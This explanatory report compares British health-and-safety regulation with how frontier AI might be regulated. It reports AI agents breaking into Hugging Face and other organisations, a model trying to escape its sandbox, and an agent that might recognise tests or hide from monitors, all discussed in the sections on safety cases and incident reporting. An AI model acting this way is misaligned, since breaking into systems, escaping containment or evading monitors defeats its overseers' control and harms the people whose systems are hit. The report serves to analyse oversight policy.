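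Hourly fees would not pay for research that concerns no particular model, such as finding better ways to test safeguards, or for investigators' time between accidents. A levy could cover both. Ofcom, the communications regulator, already charges large online platforms according to their revenue, and the pesticide charge is a levy on sales. If the same four developers each had revenue of £20 billion, a levy of just over 0.08 per cent would raise about £66 million. The levy would be cheap to collect, and the amount raised would not depend on how many models came out in a given year.

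A levy on revenue would miss some dangerous models, however, because a company that lets anyone download its model for free may have no sales of it to tax. Parliament could charge such companies according to the computing power they used in training, but it would have to rely on them to report it honestly or give the regulator a way to check.

The more serious objection to a levy is that the regulator would depend on the companies it was supposed to control. If four developers shared the £66 million equally, each would provide a quarter of the budget. If one of them threatened to leave Britain, the regulator would risk losing that money and the scientists it paid for. The HSE is much less vulnerable because the whole offshore industry provides only about 5 per cent of its money, so no oil company could seriously reduce its budget by closing a platform.

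Parliament could reduce this danger by fixing the total charge in advance and dividing it among whichever companies remained. The money could go to the Treasury, with the regulator's budget set separately. That would protect the regulator from any single company, though not from all of them acting together. Ministers might still hesitate to upset a company that was building data centres and paying for its own supervision.

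General taxation avoids most of these problems. AISI's £66 million a year costs each of the UK's 70 million people about 94p. Most of those people benefit if the regulator prevents a catastrophe, and no developer can cut off the money. General taxation is also simple, because AISI already gets its money this way.

The argument against funding the regulator from general taxation is partly about fairness. There is no obvious reason why taxpayers should pay to check the products of some of the richest companies in the world. There is also a practical objection, because the HSE's grant, which now looks dependable, fell by almost half in a decade. AI is a political priority in 2026, and ministers have been generous to AISI. They may be less generous after several years without an accident, when the regulator would find it hardest to prove that it was still needed.

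The best arrangement for AI would probably resemble the HSE's, with taxes as the main source of funding and charges on top. Taxes would pay for research, investigators and a core staff large enough to keep the regulator working in a year when nobody released a model. Developers would pay by the hour for compulsory assessments. If the Treasury insisted on recovering the remaining costs, a levy would be better than a charge for breaches, provided the companies paid it to the Treasury and Parliament set the regulator's budget for several years at a time.

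## When must a company prove safety before it starts?

Health and safety law rarely requires compulsory assessments like those AI developers might have to pay for. Anyone can open a bakery or a joinery workshop without the HSE's permission, and an inspector may never visit. The HSE reserves permissioning for certain dangerous kinds of work. For example, contractors need a licence to remove the most hazardous forms of asbestos. The requirements are stricter for operators of oil platforms and large chemical sites, who must explain in writing how they will prevent a disaster.

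### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 the day shift on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, took a safety valve off a spare pump for maintenance and covered the open pipe with a metal plate. The platform used permits to record which equipment was out of use, and the valve and the pump had separate ones. That evening the main pump stopped. The night shift found the permit for the spare pump, saw that work on the pump had not begun, and switched it on without knowing that the valve was missing. Gas escaped around the plate and exploded.

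The platform might have survived one explosion, but its internal walls could resist fire and not a blast. The fire pumps did not start automatically because the crew had switched them to manual to protect divers near the intakes. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline system, and after about 20 minutes a gas pipeline burst in the heat. The disaster killed 167 men, many of whom had gathered in the living quarters to wait for helicopters that could not land.

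Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, published his report in November 1990. Government inspectors had visited the platform the month before the disaster, and he thought their inspections were too superficial to test how the company managed safety. The inspectors worked for the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil and gas production. Cullen recommended that the HSE take over offshore safety, which it did in April 1991.

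Cullen also wanted to change what the regulator asked for. A company could obey a rule about walls and another about pumps without considering whether the walls and pumps would survive the same explosion. According to the HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (2006), his central recommendation was that the operator or owner of every installation should prepare a safety case and submit it for acceptance. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

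### What the regulator can refuse

An oil company cannot run an offshore installation without an accepted safety case. Under the current rules, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (vLex, 2015), the HSE and the Secretary of State jointly decide whether to accept it. Acceptance means the regulators are satisfied that the company has identified what could cause a major accident and has adequate equipment and management to control the risk. It does not certify that the platform is safe, and the company remains responsible if its safety case turns out to be wrong.

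The company must have its safety case accepted again before it makes a material change or dismantles a fixed platform, as Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* explains. The owner of a mobile drilling rig must submit a safety case before moving the rig into British external waters to work there.

Chemical works and fuel depots come under COMAH, the major hazards regulations. Upper-tier sites, which hold the largest quantities of dangerous substances, must send a safety report to a "competent authority", usually the HSE together with the environment agency for that part of Britain. The authority examines the report but does not formally accept it. Under *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015), it must either tell the operator its conclusions within a reasonable time or, if necessary, prohibit the site from operating. According to the HSE's *Control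 Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, the authority must prohibit operation where the precautions are "seriously deficient".

| Workplace | What the company submits | What the regulator decides | Can work start without its agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most workplaces | Nothing | Nothing in advance | Yes |
| Upper-tier chemical site | Safety report | Whether the precautions are seriously deficient | A new site must wait for the authority's conclusions, but they are not a licence |
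| Offshore installation | Safety case | Whether to accept the case | No |

The two regimes differ most when the regulator is slow or unsure. A new oil platform cannot operate until the regulator accepts its safety case, while an existing chemical works can keep running unless the regulator finds a serious deficiency. If an AI regulator were short of experts, a law based on the offshore rules would delay models, whereas one based on COMAH would allow most of them to go ahead.

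### Building a case for a petrol tank

Suppose a company wants to show that it can safely fill a petrol tank like the one that overflowed at Buncefield. It might claim that overfilling will cause an explosion less than once in 5,000 years, and that any further precaution would cost grossly more than the benefit. It would argue that an explosion could happen only if the ordinary gauge failed during a delivery, the separate cut-off switch also failed, and the escaping vapour caught fire.

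The figures in this example of the argument are invented. The tank receives 100 deliveries a year, and the gauge fails in one delivery out of 1,000, so it fails about once in ten years. If the switch also fails in one of every 100 of those cases, the tank overflows once in 1,000 years. If one overflow in ten ignites, there is an explosion once in 10,000 years, and the claim holds with some margin.

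Each figure needs evidence, such as maintenance records for the gauge, test results for the switch and studies of how vapour spreads. Engineers from outside the team should check the reasoning before the company sends the report to the authority. The authority's specialists then judge the report by published criteria, which the HSE's *Safety report assessment guidance (Technical aspects)* arranges in three levels, from general principles to detailed technical guidance. The company must review the report at least every five years, and sooner if something important changes. The engineers should revisit the calculation if the pipeline runs faster, the fuel changes or the switch fails a test.

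The calculation is right only if the switch is as reliable as the company assumes. If a missing padlock, as at Buncefield, made the switch fail half the time, an explosion would be likely once in 200 years, and the company's claim would be wrong by a factor of 25. In a good safety case, the company would therefore state who fits the padlock and who checks it.

In 2004, five years after COMAH began, the competent authority had seen little sign that operators revised their safety reports when their sites changed.

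### Did safety cases make the North Sea safer?

No British offshore accident since Piper Alpha has killed nearly as many people. Oil and gas leaks have also become less common, though not steadily. The HSE counted 61 major and significant leaks in 2008/09, the fewest since it took over offshore safety, but 85 the next year.

These figures are encouraging but weak evidence for safety cases in particular. The government and the industry made other changes after Piper Alpha, including valves that shut off pipelines in an emergency, and British oil and gas output roughly halved in the decade to 2010. Companies report the leaks themselves. The HSE's count of deaths leaves out helicopter flights, such as the one returning from a platform in April 2009 that crashed and killed all 16 people on board.

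Disasters are also too rare for their absence to prove much. Suppose that, without safety cases, an accident on the scale of Piper Alpha would happen once every 25 years on average. Even without them, the chance of having no such accident in the 33 years since the rules took effect would be about 27 per cent.

A better test is whether companies do what they promise in their safety cases, and the record is mixed. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspectors examined how the operators of nearly 100 offshore installations maintained the equipment that prevents disasters. Every installation needed an accepted safety case to operate, yet the inspectors found poor maintenance on many of them.

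### When the case becomes paperwork

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked on to a very hot air duct. A few years earlier BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had led work on a safety case for the aircraft that should have found the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), concluded that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed over its work, about 40 per cent of the hazards were still "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified".

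Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself encourages this. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people trying to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She wanted engineers to ask how the system could cause harm instead. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases work better than other methods.

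Defenders reply that a safety case can include reasons to doubt it, which assurance researchers call "defeaters". For the tank, a defeater would be "the switch may be left in its test position", and the company would have to answer it before relying on the switch. A regulator can also give the case to reviewers whose job is to find faults. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but to shorten them, rename them "risk cases", and have the operator's own people write and use them.

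These replies are convincing when the reviewers know as much as the authors. They would be less convincing for AI, where the developer's staff know the model best and want to release it.

### From oil platforms to AI models

Researchers began to adapt safety cases to advanced AI in 2024. In *Safety Cases*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments a developer could make: the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it from causing one, it could cause one but would behave well, or a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use such cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. According to the paper, rudimentary cases were already feasible, but cases for more capable models would need research breakthroughs. It did not settle when a developer should update a case after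 deployment.

AISI staff helped to work out the simplest safety argument, that the model is incapable of the harm. A 2024 template by Arthur Goemans and colleagues applies it to cyber-attacks. The developer lists how an attacker might use the model, picks test tasks that stand in for the hard steps, and shows that the model fails them even with expert help. The developer can no longer make this argument once the model passes the tests. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced preliminary evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber-attacks. A developer of such a model has to rely on safeguards or on the model's good behaviour, and both are harder to demonstrate.

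More recent work by the AI Security Institute (AISI) has moved towards shared good practice. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, but adds that AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

OpenAI has proposed going further. In September 2026, about two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. This is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

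The guidelines contain some concrete precautions. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports, they would have developers:

- check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating;
- track whether a model recognises that somebody is testing it;
- store records of its actions where nobody can alter them;
- use live monitors that can pause a run automatically.

They also ask staff to write down any dissent and senior leaders to approve the run, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He welcomes the list but doubts that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He is probably right, because the list is mostly good practices, and a safety case also has to show why those practices are enough.

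The company also doesn't need anyone outside it to accept the documents. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders can reject its advice, although a board committee oversees their decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to override that group. An oil company's directors can also overrule their own safety engineers, but not the HSE.

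### A case for letting staff use a new agent

Suppose a frontier developer wants its own engineers to use a new coding agent, a model that can run commands and work unaided for hours. The developer claims that the agent will not break into other people's computers. It argues, as in the petrol tank example, that several things would have to go wrong at once for that to happen.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Where the evidence is weak |
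|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely tries to break in | Thousands of test runs | It may recognise a test and behave better than usual |
| If it tries, the sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) contains it | Attacks on the sandbox by testers and by other strong models | The new agent may find a way out that they missed |
| If it gets out, a monitor stops it in time | Trials with planted misbehaviour | A capable agent may disguise what it is doing |
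| Staff use it only as planned | Access records and limits on tools | Engineers may connect it to new systems |

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent tries to break in once in 1,000 runs, the sandbox fails against one attempt in 100, and the monitor misses one escape in 20. The agent would then succeed once in two million runs. At 10,000 runs a day, that is one break-in every 200 days, which is already hard to call safe.

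Establishing the first figure would take many test runs. About 3,000 without a single attempt would support a rate below one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, but only if the agent behaves at work as it does in tests. The figure may also be too low. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 per cent of test runs. Testers may have chosen situations that invited an escape, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. If the rate in ordinary use were also 1.5 per cent, the invented agent would break in about once every 13 days.

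The multiplication is even less reliable because it treats the three failures as independent. An agent clever enough to find a hole in the sandbox may also be clever enough to hide from the monitor. If the monitor missed every agent that escaped, there would be a break-in every ten days, even at the original rate of one attempt in 1,000. The company can test the agent, the sandbox and the monitor separately and still know little about how they would perform together.

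### Can a written case foresee how systems interact?

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some accidents are impossible to design out. A system will sooner or later have a serious accident if it is both complex, meaning that its parts affect each other in ways nobody expected, and tightly coupled, meaning that each failure sets off the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding more parts that can interact.

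Piper Alpha fits this description fairly well. Separate permits, manual fire pumps and shared pipelines each made some sense alone, but together they helped destroy the platform. AI agents may be an even better example. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents coordinated during a cybersecurity test, so a safety case about one agent in one sandbox would have missed much of the danger. Copies of a model share its weaknesses, so they can all fail in the same way at once. A monitor built from a similar model might share those weaknesses too.

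Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, gave a more hopeful account. They studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. Staff there treated small faults as warnings, checked each other's work and practised constantly. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The researchers' account became known as high reliability theory, and it suggests that people can manage interactions that no document covered in advance.

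David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches before he resigned, has in effect asked AI companies to follow this advice. He wants them to work more like "nuclear-power plants or busy airports", Asianet Newsable reports, with several safeguards so that one person's mistake cannot cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's automatic pauses would help with Perrow's second problem by giving people time to act. But the organisations the Berkeley researchers admired had run fairly stable technology for years under leaders who put reliability ahead of output, whereas Robinson describes OpenAI as a company of "perpetual sprints".

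Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the records of America's nuclear forces. The forces looked highly reliable because they had never set off a weapon by accident, but he found a series of near misses, some of which the safety arrangements had helped to cause. He thought the evidence favoured Perrow. But Perrow's theory is hard to refute because it doesn't predict how soon an accident will happen.

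A written case can cover any interaction that somebody has imagined. Offshore companies must notify the regulator before a drilling rig works alongside a platform, and explain how they will manage the joint risks. An AI regulator could require tests with many copies of an agent running at once, and with other companies' agents present. For interactions that nobody has imagined, it would have to set conditions that limit the damage. It could let a developer run 100 copies for a month, then 1,000, and require that someone on duty be able to stop them all.

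### Why a model is harder to approve than a plant

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers start a safety case by drawing a boundary around the system and describing the conditions in which it will work. They usually also assume that people will use the system as intended. The boundary is easy to draw around a petrol tank, because the tank stays where it is and the company knows what is in it. Drawing it can be awkward even for other physical installations, such as offshore platforms. The HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005* tells inspectors that pipelines need no safety case, though the rules treat the stretch next to a platform as part of the platform.

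With general-purpose AI, each of these steps is much harder. The developer can retrain the model next week, customers can connect it to tools the developer has never seen, and criminals will misuse it. Anyone who downloads a copy can remove its safeguards. Long doubts that the engineers' methods will work for advanced AI until researchers solve some basic scientific problems. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, are more willing to adapt the methods, and apply them to models that might help with weapons or only pretend to share their developers' aims. They define a case as an argument about safety "in a given context", so a regulator could accept a model as a coding assistant with no internet access and require a new case before the developer offered it as an agent with a bank account.

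The offshore rule on material changes could deal with retraining. If the regulator had to accept every weekly update, it would have little time for other work. The original safety case could instead set limits, for example on the model's scores in tests of dangerous abilities, the tools it may use and the number of copies. An update within those limits could go ahead, but one that exceeded them, or the discovery of a new way round the safeguards, would reopen the case.

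### Training, internal use or release?

It is easiest to require approval at release, because the law can define that point and the public is about to be exposed. But much of the danger now arises before release. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation. In the same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited use by the company's own staff had revealed failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and that it had paused access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external use.

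Approval before training would come earliest, but the developer would have to write a safety case for a model that does not exist yet. The developer could describe the sandbox, the monitors and who can stop the run, but could say little about how the finished model would behave. Operators of large chemical sites face a similar problem, and they submit one safety report before construction and another before operation.

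AI approval could also come in stages. The safety case for a training run would focus on containment, and the case for internal use on the model's behaviour and its access to other systems. Before release, the developer would have to add evidence on how strangers might misuse the model. Publishing a model for anyone to download would require the strongest case, because the developer could not withdraw the copies. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly listed controls on training and internal use, evidence before release, and safeguards for irreversible release as separate gaps in the law.

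Britain could not enforce the first stage against a company that trained its model in California. Even if the company had to hand over its training records before it sold the model in Britain, any danger from the training run would have passed by then.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects on the more basic ground that he thinks nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case, even in theory, for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Because companies will be under great pressure to continue, he expects auditors to approve weak cases and dangerous work to go on with official approval. He also compares waiting for a model to fail its safety case to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Staged approval would mean braking earlier, though he would still worry about theft of the company's methods.

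The offshore regime offers an answer to his first point, at least in law. A company that cannot make its safety case may not operate, so if Westover is right about the science, the regulator should refuse the most dangerous models until the science improves. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that OpenAI made a similar proposal on 30 November. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

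An AI regulator might not refuse permission in practice. The HSE can turn down a platform because its specialists know what a good safety case looks like and because Britain can wait for the oil. An AI regulator would have to refuse a very rich company, possibly one the prime minister hopes will bring growth, because neither it nor the company understood the model well enough. Westover would rather immediately impose simple limits that don't require judging each model, such as a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. Somebody would still have to choose the cap, but inspectors would find it easier to check how much computing power a company uses than its reasons for trusting a model.

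## How does the HSE detect danger and stop it?

Most companies can start work without the HSE's permission, so it usually has to discover dangers that already exist. Its inspectors find some of them, and about half of their visits are part of campaigns on a particular hazard, such as welding fume. Employers have to report others after an accident or a near miss. Workers, union representatives and members of the public also send the HSE more than 40,000 reports of problems a year.

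An HSE inspector who finds a serious danger can stop the work that day. The Commons business committee wants an AI regulator to have a similar power, but that power is useful only if somebody notices the danger in time and the inspector can reach whoever is causing it.

### Entering, searching and stopping work

The 1974 Act lets an inspector enter a workplace without a warrant at any reasonable time, or at any time if the situation may be dangerous. She can bring a police officer if she expects someone to obstruct her. Once inside, she can take photographs and samples, copy documents, have a suspect machine dismantled, and order the company to leave the scene of an accident alone until she has finished. Anyone who may know something useful must answer her questions. Prosecutors cannot use the answers against the person who gave them, so a worker who took the guard off a machine has less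 reason to lie about it.

In the joinery workshop with the unguarded saw, the inspector might also find that the dust extractor needed repair. She could deal with the extractor by serving an improvement notice, which states what law the joiner is breaking and gives him at least 21 days to comply. She would probably serve a prohibition notice for the saw, because that kind of notice can take effect at once. She would not have to prove that he had broken any law, only believe that using the saw involved a risk of serious personal injury. Nobody could then use the saw until it had a guard, but the rest of the workshop could carry on.

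The joiner would have 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal. An appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal decides otherwise. People can be hurt while an appeal delays safety measures. Cambridgeshire County Council ran a busway, a concrete track for fast buses, on which three people died over ten years. According to Mondaq's *2025's Five Most Important UK Health & Safety Prosecutions*, the council appealed against the HSE's enforcement action instead of dealing with the risks, and more people died or were seriously injured in the meantime. A court fined the council £6 million.

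A company can also win an appeal with evidence that the inspector never had. In 2013 inspectors thought the metal stairs to the helicopter deck of a Chevron installation in the North Sea had corroded so badly that someone might fall through, and they served a prohibition notice. Chevron later had the metal tested, and the results suggested that it was strong enough. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that a tribunal may take such results into account, so an inspector can lose an appeal even if the decision to serve the notice was reasonable.

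### Prosecutions, directors and fines

A company that ignores either kind of notice commits a crime. In England and Wales the HSE prosecutes the company directly, while in Scotland it has to recommend a prosecution to the procurator fiscal, the local public prosecutor. The HSE can prosecute before an accident happens. It prosecuted Nofax Enterprises after serving nine notices on the company, and the HSE inspector said the regulator would not wait until workers were seriously injured.

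Under section 37 of the 1974 Act, directors and senior managers are also guilty of an offence if their company commits one with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. They can go to prison for up to two years, and a court can ban them from running companies. If the same rule applied to AI, a chief executive who overruled her safety team and released a dangerous model could be prosecuted because she had consented, and one who deliberately avoided asking the team for its opinion might be guilty of neglect.

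The company itself faces an unlimited fine. Judges in England and Wales follow a guideline that took effect in 2016, which starts from how blameworthy the company was and how much harm it risked, even if nobody was hurt. They then look at its turnover. These are the guideline's figures for the worst conduct and the most serious risk:

| Annual turnover | Starting point | Usual range |
|---|---|---|
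| Up to £2 million | £250,000 | £150,000 to £450,000 |
| £2 million to £10 million | £450,000 | £300,000 to £1.6 million |
| £10 million to £50 million | £1.6 million | £1 million to £4 million |
| £50 million and over | £4 million | £2.6 million to £10 million |

Judges may go above the range for a company whose turnover far exceeds £50 million, and they are supposed to set a fine large enough for management and shareholders to feel. Fines can still look small beside turnover. In 2025 British Airways, with annual turnover above £10 billion, had to pay just over £3 million after baggage handlers fell from height in two incidents at Heathrow, Mondaq reports.

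A developer with annual revenue of £20 billion takes in £10 million in less than five hours. An AI law could instead copy British data protection law, which sets the maximum fine at 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, or £800 million for the same developer. But an order to stop work would probably worry the developer more than either fine, because its rivals would carry on.

### Fewer inspectors, about 15,000 inspections

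The HSE had 1,234 inspectors in 2010/11 and 971 in 2019/20, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. By October 2025 it had 899, 27 per cent fewer than in 2010/11. Parallel Parliament's *Health and Safety Executive* (2025) shows that the 899 included trainees, managers and specialists, and that only 666 were in the grades that carry out the main programme of workplace visits.

Other counts differ because they define an inspector differently. *HSE inspector numbers fall by 25%* (Construction Enquirer, 2017) reports figures obtained by the union Unite of 1,311 inspectors in 2010 and 980 at the end of 2016. The decline looks even steeper from 1994, when the number peaked at more than 1,570 (Hansard, 1996), but the HSE was then also responsible for the railways and nuclear power, which now have their own regulators.

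The latest inspection count is in the HSE's performance report for 2025/26 (2026). The latest breakdown of the HSE's notices is a year older. The figures for prosecutions and fines come from the HSE's annual meeting in July, as summarised in Gordons LLP's *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026).

| Activity | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Planned inspections, not counting major hazard sites | 14,927 | 2025/26 (provisional) |
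| Improvement notices | About 3,200 | 2024/25 |
| Prohibition notices | About 1,200 | 2024/25 |
| Prosecutions | 250 | Year to July 2026 |
| Fines | £34.5 million | Year to July 2026 |

The HSE's planned inspections average about 22 a year for each of its 666 inspectors. The inspectors also have to investigate accidents, and the HSE had nearly 5,500 investigations due for completion in 2025/26. It won 88 per cent of its prosecutions in the latest year, down from 96 per cent in 2024/25. The campaign magazine Hazards complains that inspections have fallen by more than a third in a decade and that the average worker is unlikely ever to meet an HSE inspector at work.

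### Does enforcement prevent deaths and injuries?

Deaths are the usual evidence of how safe work is because an employer can't easily hide one. In 1974, accidents at work killed 651 employees, not counting the self-employed. According to HSE's *Latest annual work-related fatalities published* (2026), annual deaths fell from 495 workers in 1981 to 126 in the latest figures, and most of that fall had happened by 2005/06, when 217 died. The latest rate is 0.37 deaths per 100,000 workers.

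Much of this fall could have happened without any workplace becoming safer. Suppose a country has five million factory workers, of whom five in every 100,000 die at work each year, and five million office workers, of whom 0.5 in every 100,000 do. It will have 275 deaths a year. If four million of the factory workers move to offices and both death rates stay the same, it will have 95. The closure of Britain's mines and shipyards will have reduced deaths in the same way.

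Comparing one industry with itself over time avoids this problem. In construction, the death rate fell from one worker in 21,000 in 1999/2000 to one in 80,000 in 2025/26, or 25 deaths among roughly two million workers. With so few deaths, the rate could be noticeably worse next year, but building work has clearly become safer. Inspectors may deserve some of the credit, along with better equipment and clients who refuse to hire careless contractors. It is hard to give inspectors all the credit, because deaths kept falling while the HSE lost more than a quarter of its inspectors.

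The count in HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) also excludes fatal diseases and most transport accidents. In 2024 mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, killed 2,146 people, many of whom had breathed in the dust before the 1980s. Ingham's *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year* (2026) reports that 1.8 million workers had an illness in 2025/26 that they blamed on their work. Because some work-related diseases take decades to appear, having fewer inspectors could do a lot of harm before it showed in the figures.

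The best evidence on inspections themselves comes from California, where the state's safety agency randomly chose some of the workplaces it visited. This matters because inspectors normally go where they expect trouble, which makes inspected companies look worse than the rest. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson took 409 workplaces in high-hazard industries that the agency had randomly inspected between 1996 and 2006, and matched each with a similar one that it could have picked but did not.

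Inspections cut the rate of injuries that led to compensation claims by 9.4 per cent and the cost of those injuries by 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close. They could not measure whether fear of a visit made other employers more careful, so the total benefit may be larger.

This is good evidence for inspecting dangerous factories, probably including British ones. It is much weaker evidence for inspecting AI developers, because the Californian inspectors were looking for familiar hazards in places where injuries were frequent enough to measure a change. With four developers and a few serious incidents a year, nobody could detect a 9 per cent improvement, so an AI regulator would have to justify its inspections in some other way.

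### Reporting accidents and near misses

Because inspectors visit so few workplaces, employers have to tell the authorities when things go wrong. The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013, known as RIDDOR, put this duty on a "responsible person", usually the employer or whoever controls the premises. That person must report work-related deaths, serious injuries such as amputations, and injuries that keep a worker from normal duties for more than seven days. They must also report certain diseases and some injuries to the public.

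The part most relevant to AI is a list of "dangerous occurrences", which employers must report even if nobody is hurt. If a crane collapses in an empty yard, for example, the employer must notify the authorities without delay and send a full report within ten days. The employer doesn't have to work out why the crane fell. The regulator can then warn other employers that use the same type of crane.

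Many employers do not report what they should. In 2025/26 about 688,000 workers told a government survey they had been injured at work, while employers reported 58,298 injuries to employees, according to Ingham. Most of the gap is legitimate, because a minor cut is not reportable. A fairer comparison uses only injuries that kept people off work for more than seven days. The survey estimate for these was 124,000 in 2024/25, when employers reported 59,219 injuries of all kinds, so employers probably report fewer than half of the injuries they should. The HSE also notes that the rate employers report has been falling, while the survey rate is about the same as in 2018/19. A regulator relying only on employers' reports would therefore conclude that work was becoming safer.

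The HSE's *Consultation on proposals for The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences* (2026), which ran from April to July, proposes clearer definitions, more reportable diseases, a simpler form and a longer list of dangerous occurrences. The existing list was written largely for oil platforms, mines and quarries. People working in compressed air in a British tunnel had to make an emergency escape when water suddenly flooded their chamber, but nobody had to report the incident. The list includes blowouts at oil wells but not at geothermal wells, although the danger is much the same.

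The HSE wants to fill these gaps and to add falling objects, overturned construction machines and whipping concrete hoses to the list. None of the additions concerns software. The HSE expects about 890 more reports a year at a cost of £27,000, or roughly £30 each, so cost is a weak argument against a similar list for AI.

Employers must currently report certain diving incidents only if the incidents cause a "significant risk" of injury. The HSE has proposed deleting those words because employers often use them to avoid reporting. AI developers would be tempted to do the same if the law required them to report only "serious" incidents and let them decide which ones were serious.

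### What would the Hugging Face breach have required?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and reached its production database. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

RIDDOR did not require anyone to report any of this. The agents injured no one, break-ins by software are not on its list of reportable incidents, and the regulations do not cover American companies' work in America. The HSE would not have been the right regulator anyway. It says its work on AI covers AI that affects health and safety in workplaces where it enforces the law, and AI in the design and supply of work equipment.

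A British AI law could have its own list of dangerous occurrences, which might include these:

- An agent enters someone else's computer system without permission.
- An agent gets out of the environment in which its developer meant to confine it.
- Staff try to stop an agent and cannot.
- Somebody steals or leaks a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work.

Each of these events either happened or did not, so a developer would have less room to argue that it was too minor to mention. The Hugging Face breach would have met the first two descriptions. If RIDDOR's deadlines ran from the moment a company discovered the event, the reports would have been due as follows.

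| Date | Event | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break in | None, unless one of the companies noticed |
| 16 July at the latest | Hugging Face knows of the attack | Immediate notice from Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents | Immediate notice from OpenAI |
| 30 July | | Full report from OpenAI |

RIDDOR normally relies on one responsible person to report an incident, but in this case a duty on both companies to report would have been better. A regulator that had Hugging Face's report on 16 July could have asked every frontier developer whether it had been running agents that might be responsible. OpenAI might then have recognised its own agents up to four days sooner.

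Any reporting duty would also have a weakness, because a company may not notice what its agents have done, whereas everybody on a building site knows when a crane falls. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that went back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI's agent in an Australian Medicare portal took months to come to light. Neal Swaelens of Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting would need to come with proper monitoring of what agents are doing. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but these delays support his point. Developers would need a duty to keep records of their agents' actions and search them for break-ins.

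In October the government said it would amend its cyber security bill to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses. If the amendment puts a duty only on operators of essential services, as Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute fears it might, neither company in this case would have had to report anything.

### What could a prohibition notice have ordered?

Under the present law, an inspector could probably do nothing about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a website for software developers. She would have to believe that they posed a risk of serious personal injury. She could argue that the agents might next break into a hospital, but a tribunal could easily find this risk too remote. An AI law would need a broader test, such as a risk of serious harm to people or to computer systems they depend on.

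With that test, and with jurisdiction over OpenAI, the inspector could have served a notice on 20 July. It might have required OpenAI to stop running the agents involved, and any others of similar ability under the same conditions, until the company showed it could confine them. The notice need not have closed ChatGPT, just as the joiner's notice left the rest of his workshop open. Such a narrow order would be easier to defend on appeal, and inspectors would be less afraid to use it.

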